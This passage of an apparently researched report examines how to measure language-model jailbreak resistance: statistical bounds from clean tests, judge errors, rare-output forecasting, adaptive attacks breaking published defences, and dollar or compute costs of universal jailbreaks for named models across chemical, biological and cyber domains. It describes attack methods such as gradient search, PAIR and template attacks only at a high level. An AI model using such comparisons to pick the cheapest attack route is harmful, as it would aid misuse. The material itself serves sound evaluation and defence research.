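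Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to notify all affected developers at once, give them a limited time to fix the problem and then let the researcher publish. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for ordinary software since 1988. Publishing before a fix would let anyone use the attack, so the delay helps only if developers can patch in time.

Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and that reporting programmes are therefore the wrong solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Results from Peng and colleagues partly support this, since one example per strategy was enough to make unseen variants considerably less effective. But Anthropic's draft scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and would take a long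 time to patch.

None of this can permanently stop a jailbreak from working on an open-weight model. DeepSeek can release a safer version, but it can't change the copies of V4-Pro that people have already downloaded. New users can keep using a jailbreak found in a $400 search on such a model for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

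## What tests with few or no failures can establish

A developer that releases a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to judge the model's safety before release. If it tests the model on a million prompts and finds no harmful answers, the true failure rate may still be above zero, but a short calculation gives a plausible upper limit.

### The rule of three

If each of n independent trials fails with a small probability p, the chance that none fails is close to e^(−np). When a test finds no failures, statisticians commonly rule out values of p that would give that result less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. FAR.AI uses this rule when none of its randomly generated attacks works on a model.

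A million trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as three per million, or 3,000 failures a day at a billion prompts a day. If the test finds one failure, the equation must also include the chance of exactly one failure, so it becomes e^(−np) × (1 + np) = 0.05. The upper bound then rises to about 4.7 per million, and with two failures it is about 6.3 per million.

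Establishing a very low failure rate by testing takes many trials. A bound of one in a billion takes three billion clean trials, and a bound of 2^−128 would take about 10^39. If the true failure rate equals the bound of 3/n that n clean trials establish, an attacker who draws prompts the same way as the tester needs about 0.23n attempts for an even chance of success. So the developer has to run more than four clean trials for every attempt it wants to force on the attacker, whereas a cipher designer can force more attempts with far less work by lengthening the key.

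The trials also have to be independent. A developer that samples 10,000 answers to each of 100 prompts has a million answers but has tested only 100 prompts. If it finds none of them vulnerable, it can conclude only that fewer than about 3% of prompts are.

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 plain paraphrases of each harmful request, without trying to make them jailbreaks. For Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a request about xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase. A developer who sampled a million answers to the original wording would have had a 39% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The rule of three would then have put the failure rate below three per million, which is correct for that wording,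 but the worst paraphrase fails about 63,000 times as often as that upper bound.

### False alarms and missed failures

The calculation assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, a million trials with no detected failures are consistent with a rate of up to six failures per million instead of three.

Judges can also mark harmless answers as harmful, and repeated attempts make such a false alarm more likely. If the judge makes this error with probability f on each harmless answer, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K harmless answers is 1 − (1 − f)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge with f = 1% and an attack that gets 50 attempts at each request. The attack would appear to succeed on 39.5% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. With 500 attempts, it would appear to succeed on 99%.

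Those error rates are hypothetical, but Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how much the choice of judge matters. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, the attack succeeded on none of the requests according to all three of their judges. With 100 answers per request, it succeeded on every request according to a judge that only checks for refusal phrases, on 80% according to a trained classifier and on 50% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. Some of the answers judged harmful were incoherent text containing words from the request.

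A false alarm rate of 0.7% could have produced the 50% result even if there were no real successes. An informal manual review found real successes on about 42% of the requests, which suggests that the strictest judge was mostly right.

In a search for one-in-a-million failures, a judge with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would flag about 100 harmless answers for each real failure. People can check the flagged answers by hand, but they can't read the other million, so this review removes false alarms without finding missed failures. An automated attack may also make the judge less accurate, because a program that searches for high scores can find answers that fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues warn about this and checked all their successful attacks by hand.

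### Forecasting from the most vulnerable prompts

The rule of three uses only passes and failures, but a tester can learn more by measuring how close each prompt came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, which is the q(x) in the earlier comparison between averages and maximums. Prompts with elicitation probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a billion will both nearly always pass a single trial, but the first is much more dangerous.

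Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among n prompts. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, the share of prompts scoring above ψ should often fall exponentially at high scores. The logarithm of that share then follows a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest scores and extend. In terms of the original probabilities, this gives

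−log Q(n) = C × n^−k

where C and k come from the fitted line.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, when n grows tenfold. If it keeps halving, one prompt in 10,000 will fail more than 1% of the time, and one in 100,000 more than 10% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly find no failures.

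Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse with 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, and the researchers removed any that contained the key fact. They used 100 to 1,000 of the remaining prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and their base versions. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the key fact, which they could calculate without sampling answers.

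They compared their method with one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They call this method log-normal because it makes −log p log-normal, whereas in Biroli's model p itself is log-normal. The table converts the average errors, which they report as base-10 logarithms, into factors:

| Forecast | Extending the ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
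| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |

The log-normal method did worse because its fit depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which are far more numerous. It underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the other method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

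An average error of a factor of 47 is large, although many of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute errors were below 0.02. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key fact. The average error there was only a factor of about 1.5, probably in part because the probabilities were much higher. None of the team's forecasts went more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the test, so forecasts for billions of prompts would depend on the line staying straight much further out.

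This kind of forecast is useful for accidents. When nobody is searching for failures, future prompts should resemble past ones, so the natural failure rate is the right quantity to extrapolate. A developer can take test prompts from past conversations or a small trial release. Unlike best-of-N forecasts, which depend on the requests that are hardest to break, these forecasts depend on the prompts that are easiest to break.

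The forecasts assume that users don't adapt. Even in the misuse experiment, the simulated attackers wrote their prompts without seeing any of the target's responses. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their prompts to the model, but they did not test this. The short text that raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's compliance from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% shows how large the error could be. A curve fitted to the direct requests would not have predicted that jump, because none of them contained the text. Repeating the forecast on live traffic, as Jones and colleagues suggest, could detect a new jailbreak, but only after people had started using it.

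### Probabilities too small to sample

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force requires. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. For example, if the original model was 1,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of a failure. The method requires access to the model's weights. Some estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check against the 10,000 ordinary samples the researchers had for each request.

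In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) study a similar problem in which the prompt is random instead of the answer. Their model always chooses its most likely next token, and they estimate how often a random prompt makes it choose one particular token. They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, so that they could find the true probabilities by running 2^32 (4.3 billion) random prompts from each of eight distributions. Even that many prompts produce only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event.

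Wu and Hilton compared two families of methods. Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the token and gives less weight to those the search favoured more. Activation extrapolation runs ordinary prompts, records the model's internal activity and estimates how often that activity would be extreme enough to produce the token. One version splits each recording into two parts, assumes that the parts vary independently, and recombines parts from different prompts to turn n recordings into n^2 artificial ones. They found that importance sampling was more accurate and that both families did better than plain random sampling.

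Their scoring method couldn't handle estimates of zero, so they first adjusted all the estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no prompt that produced them. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's new method, which approaches the rare event through a series of more common ones, did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, as they might be in a safety test, activation extrapolation did better because it tended to err on the high side.

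Importance sampling has to find examples of a failure, which may be impossible even when the failure's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any text into a 256-bit value. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt's SHA-256 value equals one specific number. About one prompt in 2^256 should qualify, but there is no known practical way to find one, because cryptographers designed SHA-256 to resist this kind of search. In this case, a tiny failure rate does come with an enormous work factor. However, someone who picked a prompt first and then built the model to misbehave on its value could trigger the misbehaviour at once.

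The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now wants to calculate such probabilities from a network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so that the probability of all three is 10^−18. Estimating the three conditions' probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas estimating the catastrophe's probability directly would take about 10^18. But if the conditions always occurred together, the catastrophe's probability would be one in a million, and an estimate that assumed independence would be a trillion times too low. An attacker would look for prompts that bring the conditions together.

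In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) got such calculations to work for simple networks with random, untrained weights. Using about as much computing as 5,700 random samples need, they estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. For probabilities that small, sampling with the same amount of computing is less accurate than guessing zero. The method has no comparable guarantee for trained networks.

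The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use these estimates during training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the goal as training a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small. One process would look for the distribution of inputs on which catastrophes are most likely, while another would train the model to avoid them. This would account for an attacker's freedom to choose prompts. The trained models in the Wu and Hilton benchmark had at most four layers, so the plan is still far from working on a chatbot.

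### Twelve defences with low reported failure rates

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks that Nasr and colleagues chose and adjusted for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Two defences that change the wording around untrusted text had attack success rates as low as 1% on a standard set of fixed attacks, but above 95% against an adaptive search. For Meta SecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Among four filters that screen for prompt injections, the most resistant let through 71% of the adaptive attacks.

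Most of the original tests used lists of known attacks, or general attack programs with small budgets that nobody had adapted to the defence. Many developers had also built their defences using examples of known attacks, which made good results on similar examples more likely. A larger test of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because running a million more fixed attacks on Meta SecAlign would only have given a more precise estimate of their success rate, which was about 2%.

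Nasr and colleagues conclude that evaluators should try as hard as possible to break a defence, and that failing to break it is informative only after a serious attempt. They want companies to tell human red-teamers how a defence works. They advise researchers to attack their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to attack them.

A serious attack that fails shows that particular people, with particular knowledge and a particular budget, didn't break the defence, but it can't prove that the defence is secure. A report of a failed attack is therefore much more useful if it includes those details about the attackers. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computing because they wanted to see whether the defences could be broken at all, so their success rates don't show how much work a break requires.

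### How cryptographers gain confidence

Cryptographers can't prove a cipher secure by failing to break it either, but they give attackers a long time to try. In 1997, NIST asked for designs for a new standard cipher, published them and invited anyone to attack them. In 2000, it chose the design that became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In 2011, researchers published an attack on the full 128-bit version that needed about 2^126 operations, about a quarter as many as trying every key. The design had stayed the same throughout, so each failed attack added to the evidence about the cipher people were using.

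Cryptographers also use reductions, which are proofs that anyone who could break a system could also solve a well-studied problem. In an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, the sender squares a message and keeps the remainder after dividing by N, the product of two secret primes. Suppose a program could undo this by finding square roots. Someone could pick a random number r, give the program the remainder of r^2 and get back a root s. There are normally four roots, and the program's input is the same whichever one r was, so half the time s is neither r nor −r. In that case r − s shares exactly one prime factor with N, which a standard algorithm finds quickly. Breaking the scheme in this way is therefore at least as hard as factoring N.

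This proof covers every possible program, including ones nobody has thought of, which no amount of testing can do. It assumes that factoring is hard, which people believe mainly because so many have failed to find a fast method for ordinary computers. It also covers only attackers who have to recover messages on their own. An attacker who can get the owner to decrypt chosen messages can use the same procedure to factor N and break the scheme completely.

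Language models have much weaker support of both kinds. Determined public attacks usually succeed, and developers replace or retrain their models so often that a record of failed attacks has little time to build up. Nobody has proved that jailbreaking a commercial chatbot would require solving a problem like factoring.

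## Measuring the cost of an attack in computation, queries and dollars

Without a proof of that kind, the only way to measure a language model's work factor is to attack the model and count the resources the attack uses. Testers have counted queries, arithmetic operations, hours and dollars, and how resistant a model looks can depend on which unit they choose.

### What each unit leaves out

Queries are the easiest to count. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 49 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra for an even chance of success, and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. In practice, the chance varies from one attempt to another. A query count also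 leaves out any work the attacker did beforehand. Someone who has spent days running a gradient search on an open model may need only one query to a commercial one.

A count of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs, includes the search on the open model. The count doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware, so it can be used to compare attacks that work in very different ways. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, used it to compare five attacks. On Llama 2 7B, gradient search succeeded on 36% of requests and PAIR on 4%, while a random search that starts from a template succeeded on 82%. The random search also used computation most efficiently, so a tester who tried only the other two would have badly overestimated the attacker's work. Boreiko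 and colleagues also warn that a defence can look robust just because testing attacks against it takes so much computation.

FLOPs leave out human effort, which testers measure in hours. Davies reported that experts needed about five hours to jailbreak models for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. These hours depend on who does the work and don't include the years the expert spent learning to do it.

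A dollar figure can combine wages and computing costs, but testers often count only what they pay to use the model, which depends on the developer's prices. If the developer halved its prices, its model would seem half as secure even though its safeguards hadn't changed.

An attacker also risks losing accounts or being identified. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by FAR.AI, describes a race in which attackers try one model after another until they succeed, give up or draw enough attention to be caught. Attacks draw much more attention on some models than on others. When Timm and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, Anthropic's systems blocked every one before Claude Fable 5 could answer. Google's systems blocked nearly all the biological requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro but almost none of the others. Trying 1,000 attacks on eight requests each takes 8,000 messages.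 If disguised requests are blocked about as often as plain ones, that search would be easy to notice on Fable 5 but hard to notice on Gemini, except in biology.

All these counts usually leave out the work of inventing the attack. In *Claudini*, for instance, the computing budget for each attack excludes the 100 automated experiments that produced the attacks. This omission matters much more to someone who needs a new method than to someone copying a published one.

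### Success as a function of computation

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues measured an attack's computation by adding up the operations performed by the target model, any attacker model and the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that checked each answer. Their rule of thumb was that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, and that computing gradients adds about twice that number.

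The study ran three attacks for up to ten steps per request. The attack that takes the least computation randomly picks one of eight ready-made templates for disguising the request at each step. PAIR has a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite the prompt. The gradient search by Zou and colleagues takes the most computation, testing 128 token swaps at each step. The targets were ten open models from three families, with at most 8 billion parameters each, and the requests came from two standard collections, HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

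For each limit on the number of steps, they plotted the share of requests broken against the average computation spent per request. They call this a risk-compute curve, and summarise it by the computation at which the attack first breaks half the requests. Here are the results on HarmBench for four stages in the training of one model, Tulu 3 8B, in trillions of operations:

| Latest stage of training | Gradient search | PAIR | Templates |
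|---|---|---|---|
| General text only | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Example answers | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Preferences between answers | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tasks with checkable answers | 504 | 72 | 26 |

Training on example answers made the model much harder to break, but later training stages undid part of this. Within ten steps, the template attack succeeded on 50% of requests after training on example answers, 67% after preference training and 90% after the final stage. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewarding correct answers to checkable tasks may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse.

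Dedicated safety training also had mixed effects. On a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers had trained further to resist harmful requests, the cost of breaking half the requests was 43% higher for PAIR and 16% higher for templates than on the ordinary version. But gradient search broke 67% of requests on the safety-trained version, compared with 36% on the ordinary one. The training had used attacks in natural language, which look nothing like the strings that gradient search produces. Protection also varied by subject. On the safety-trained version, the template attack needed about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

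Larger models take more computation to attack. Between the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the computation needed for 50% success rose 20-fold for gradient search (from 20 trillion operations to 400 trillion) and 2.8-fold for templates (from 8.2 trillion to 22.8 trillion). Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of computation but poorly against those that need little.

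Much of the contrast comes from the judge's computation. A 0.5B model needs only about 0.25 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer, so nearly all of the 8.2 trillion must have been used to judge the answers, which takes about the same computation whatever the size of the target. The target's own computation in the template attack probably also rose more than 20-fold. Success rates are better evidence for the conclusion because they don't depend on the judge's computation. Gradient search's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, while the template attack's fell only from 99% to 94%.

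The 20-fold rise in the attacker's cost is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because most of it comes from running a bigger model. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each legitimate question costs its owner about 15 times as much to answer.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested transfer by running the gradient search on one model and sending the resulting text to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a commercial model. (They identify the first model as Tulu 3 8B when describing the experiment, but as Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results.) Success rose quickly and then levelled off at 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. They infer that more computation would not have helped. Ten steps are too few to be sure, because they test only 1,280 swaps, compared with 256,000 in the original attack. The "not reached" entries in the table are uncertain for the same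 reason.

PAIR's cost figures may be too low for a different reason, which is that its judge can count harmless answers as successes. In one printed example, the original request was for a way to download pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth step, the attacker model had turned it into a request for help sharing open-source software, and the judge marked the harmless answer as unsafe. The judge was given the rewritten request but not the original, so it couldn't detect that the attack had drifted off topic.

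### Why 2^49 operations are not 49 bits of security

The 521 trillion operations for gradient search on Tulu 3 are about 2^49. This is far fewer than the 2^128 operations needed to break a standard cipher, but the two numbers measure different things, so we can't conclude that the model has 49 bits of security.

Cryptographers rate a system by the best known attack, and on the same model the template attack needed only 41 trillion operations, or about 2^45. This is an upper limit on the work required, since a better attack may exist. A cipher's rating is also an upper limit, but cryptographers have spent decades trying to lower it, while the limit here comes from three attacks of at most ten steps.

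Having the model write one ordinary answer accounts for 42 of the 49 bits. The gradient search took as much computation as about 130 such answers, which adds the other 7 bits. The template attack took as much as ten answers, which adds a little over 3 bits. With a cipher, by contrast, the attacker has to do about 2^128 times as much work as the legitimate user.

An attacker who does half the expected work on a cipher has the same chance of success against every key. The 521 trillion, however, is an average over requests. The attack succeeded at the first step for some of them, but had not succeeded after ten steps for 48%. An attacker therefore can't use the average to predict how much work one particular request will take.

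A count of operations is also a poor predictor of running time. A processor that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would finish 521 trillion in about five seconds. The gradient runs actually took three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each, partly because moving data takes time that the count does not include. At a rental price of $2 an hour, three minutes would cost ten cents.

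### The price of a reusable attack

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the dollar cost of a more valuable result, a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues screened their random and expert-guided attacks on eight requests per domain, then retested the promising ones on 24 others. They tested the attacks that passed on the full set of 72, where an attack had to succeed on more than 75%.

The AI Security Leaderboard reports two kinds of cost. One is the average cost per universal jailbreak, which is the total cost of testing random attacks on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This average was $58 for Grok 4.5, with 63 jailbreaks found, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 18, so the totals were about $3,700 and $5,000. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the average on Grok was $24 for jailbreaks for cyberattacks. The announcement also says that $58 was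 enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

An attacker needs one jailbreak, not 63, and many of the 63 may be variants of the same idea. The other kind of cost is therefore a modelled estimate of what an attacker would spend to find the first one. It multiplies four factors:

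cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

The price per attempt depends on the length of the messages and the company's prices. The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests. In the cost model, the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops any that work on fewer than half. Each candidate that passes gets 95 more attempts, for a total of 103, which is about the number needed to distinguish reliably between a jailbreak that works 75% of the time and one that works 85% of the time. If 10% of candidates pass the screen, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate.

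The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the number expected to pass both tests. If 20 out of 1,000 would pass, the attacker tries 50 on average. Redundancy is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and rises as they overlap, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten separate tricks. At one cent per attempt and a redundancy of 2, the attack in the example costs $0.01 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $17.50.

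The real estimates are higher:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

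For cyberattacks on Grok, the first jailbreak costs $206 under the cost model, although the average was $24. The average counts in full the near-duplicates and attacks that barely clear the threshold, which the cost model discounts.

The estimates also depend on how much the attacker does to save money. Without the initial screen, the typical cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues varied several such settings and found that the models' ranking stayed the same, so it is more trustworthy than any of the dollar amounts.

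### Where the $14,200 comes from

The $14,200 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, not a sum anyone paid to break them. When no attack in the pool is universal, the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace the zero with 3, the upper limit that the rule of three allows after a test with no successes. If a universal jailbreak exists among attacks of this sort, they are 95% confident that finding it by this method would cost at least $14,200.

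The floor depends on the amount of testing. Trying twice as many attacks, again without success, would have doubled it, and trying a tenth as many would have lowered it to about $1,400 for the same models. The floor is also the same for all four models, despite their different prices, and for attackers who skip the screen. By the formula, skipping the screen should make a hopeless candidate about 13 times as expensive to reject, so $14,200 is at best a rough figure.

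FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold spread comes from comparing Grok's average of $58 with this lower bound. Using the modelled cost for both, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is at least 139-fold for chemical weapons and at least 69-fold for cyberattacks. The gap could be much larger, since there is no corresponding upper bound.

Even Grok and Gemini reached the floor in biology, and the automatic judges may be part of the reason. The judges missed 24% of the real successes identified by human labels overall, and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biological requests would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses can't be that uniform, because ten of the expert's attacks passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3, but the judges probably still missed some universal jailbreaks.

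Timm and colleagues also excluded every attack that adapts to its target, such as PAIR or gradient search, because running these on so many requests would have cost too much. They say such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The floor therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who uses one. CNAS noted that the UK's AI Security Institute needed only hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5. That jailbreak may not have met FAR.AI's definition of universal, but at $500 an hour, $14,200 pays for 28 hours of an expert's time.

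Expertise made a large difference even without adaptation, since the red-teamer's attacks were universal far more often than the random ones. The dollar figures exclude the red-teamer's wages and experience, as well as the cost of building FAR.AI's collection of techniques. Timm and colleagues say that for an attacker without their tools, the figures are useful only for comparing models.

### Letting a market set the price

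The price somebody accepts to find an attack would include wages, tools and experience. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring software security this way, using rewards to find a system's cost to break. It defined this as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in the system.

If a company offers $5,000 for a way to break into a rival's product and somebody supplies one, the product's cost to break is at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought it for the same price. To find a lower limit for its own product, the company pays for every reported vulnerability, fixes each one and waits until the reports stop. The reward is then the lower limit, because anyone who could find another vulnerability for less would have an incentive to do so. Schechter recommended starting with a low reward and raising it gradually,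 so that the company doesn't overpay for easy discoveries.

The upper limit is easy to apply to language models. If a researcher sells a universal jailbreak for $5,000, the model could be broken for $5,000. The lower limit is more doubtful, because an unclaimed reward may mean that jailbreaks are hard to find or that researchers dislike the confidentiality agreement. The method also assumes that each repair makes the next vulnerability harder to find. For ordinary software, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. For language models, patches for jailbreaks often leave variants working.

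The price of an exploit can also understate the cost of finding it when the seller has many customers. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) describes hackers selling a way to exploit a serious Windows flaw for $4,000 to any buyer. Ten sales would have earned them $40,000, so the flaw could have cost far more than $4,000 to find. Schechter similarly wrote that a system costing $1,000 to break can protect $100 only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Schechter and Smith's *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief* later studied thieves who use one vulnerability against many organisations.

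The danger of an attack depends on more than the cost of finding it. *Economics of Software Security* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes a program's security strength, measured by the expected cost of finding a vulnerability, from its security risk, which also depends on how many potential adversaries the program has. FAR.AI says in its announcement that its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it.

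### Bellovin's objection

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued in 2006 that nobody could usefully measure the strength of software. Engineers can rate a safe by how long it resists a burglar with given tools. But software is brittle, because any program may contain a bug, and one well-chosen input can defeat a defence that withstood every earlier attack.

If an attacker can defeat defences one at a time, each new layer only adds its own difficulty to the total. If each layer takes 1,000 attempts to break, ten layers take 10,000. If the attacker had to break all ten at once, with no way of telling which had failed, it would take 1,000^10 = 10^30 attempts, or about 100 bits of work. Bellovin wanted defences whose difficulties multiply like this, so that even weak layers would combine into a measurable level of difficulty, but he thought nobody knew how to build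 them.

USENIX's *Resolved*, an account of a debate at a workshop on security metrics, gives the opposing case. Andrew Jaquith argued that other fields have ways to measure their performance and that digital security needs them too. He admitted that measurements without a theory behind them would not be enough in the end, but he wanted people to start measuring something. Schechter had already answered that real people, not all-powerful adversaries, break into systems, so the useful question is how hard that is for them.

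Both replies are good reasons to collect the numbers, but the numbers are still brittle. Adding one prefix made the best-of-N attack about 20 times as efficient on an unchanged model. A new technique could make FAR.AI's figures outdated just as suddenly. NIST also observed that people had reported relatively little about security metrics that had proved useful in practice.

Bellovin later took a milder position, writing with Stolfo and Evans in *Measuring Security* that any security metric requires assumptions and abstractions. The $102 figure for Grok 4.5 is informative when read with its assumptions. It is the cost of finding a universal chemical jailbreak in July 2026 with FAR.AI's tools, by random search and without adapting to the model.

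Some developers prefer to measure a jailbreak by more than a single price. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on one for ordinary software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

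## Whether more spending on defence raises the attacker's cost

The cost of an attack applies to one model at one moment. Whether a developer has a setting that works like key length depends on how that cost changes as the developer spends more on defence. Let d be the developer's spending on defence and A(d) the least an attacker must then spend for a given chance of success. For d to act as a security parameter, A(d) must grow faster than any polynomial in d.

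### How to read a cost curve

Suppose the computation needed to run a cipher is proportional to the length of its key. Doubling the defender's computation, d, then squares the attacker's work, A, for example from 2^64 to 2^128 guesses. If A instead follows a power law, d^c, doubling d always multiplies A by 2^c, whatever the starting value of d. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope c, while the cipher's curve keeps getting steeper.

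Measurements can't prove that the attacker's cost outgrows every polynomial, which is the cryptographer's test, because some polynomial passes through any finite number of points. But they can show the slope of the curve on a log-log plot and whether it is rising. At a slope of 1, the attacker's cost grows in proportion to the defender's, and below 1 it grows more slowly. A slope of 3 would fail the cryptographer's test but still be very useful, since ten times the spending would make attacks 1,000 times as expensive.

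FAR.AI's prices for a universal cyber jailbreak differ at least 69-fold between models, but the companies don't publish what they spent on safeguards, so comparing their models doesn't show how much the attacker's cost rises with defence spending. That spending also takes several forms. A developer pays for training once, but pays for longer reasoning and for classifiers on every query. False refusals also burden honest users.

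### Larger models and training on attacks

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured such a curve directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam, then attacked them by adding short strings to the text.

Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably make it harder to attack. On film reviews, gradient search fooled the smallest model almost every time and a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that gradient search cost 20 times as much on a larger chat model, but mostly because the larger model costs more to run. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' scores on a standard capability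 test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition.

Adversarial training means attacking a model and then training it to respond correctly to the attacks. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

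They then plotted the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so doubling the training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, the defender would have to quadruple the training to double the computation needed for an attack. These lines are based on up to 60 rounds of training for the smallest models but only about five for the largest.

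The lines for larger models lay higher, and Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computation than training it to resist. That would help defenders, but it wouldn't make size or training a security parameter. The point where attack and training take equal computation also has no special importance, because the training protects against every later attack, while the attacker's figure is for a single input.

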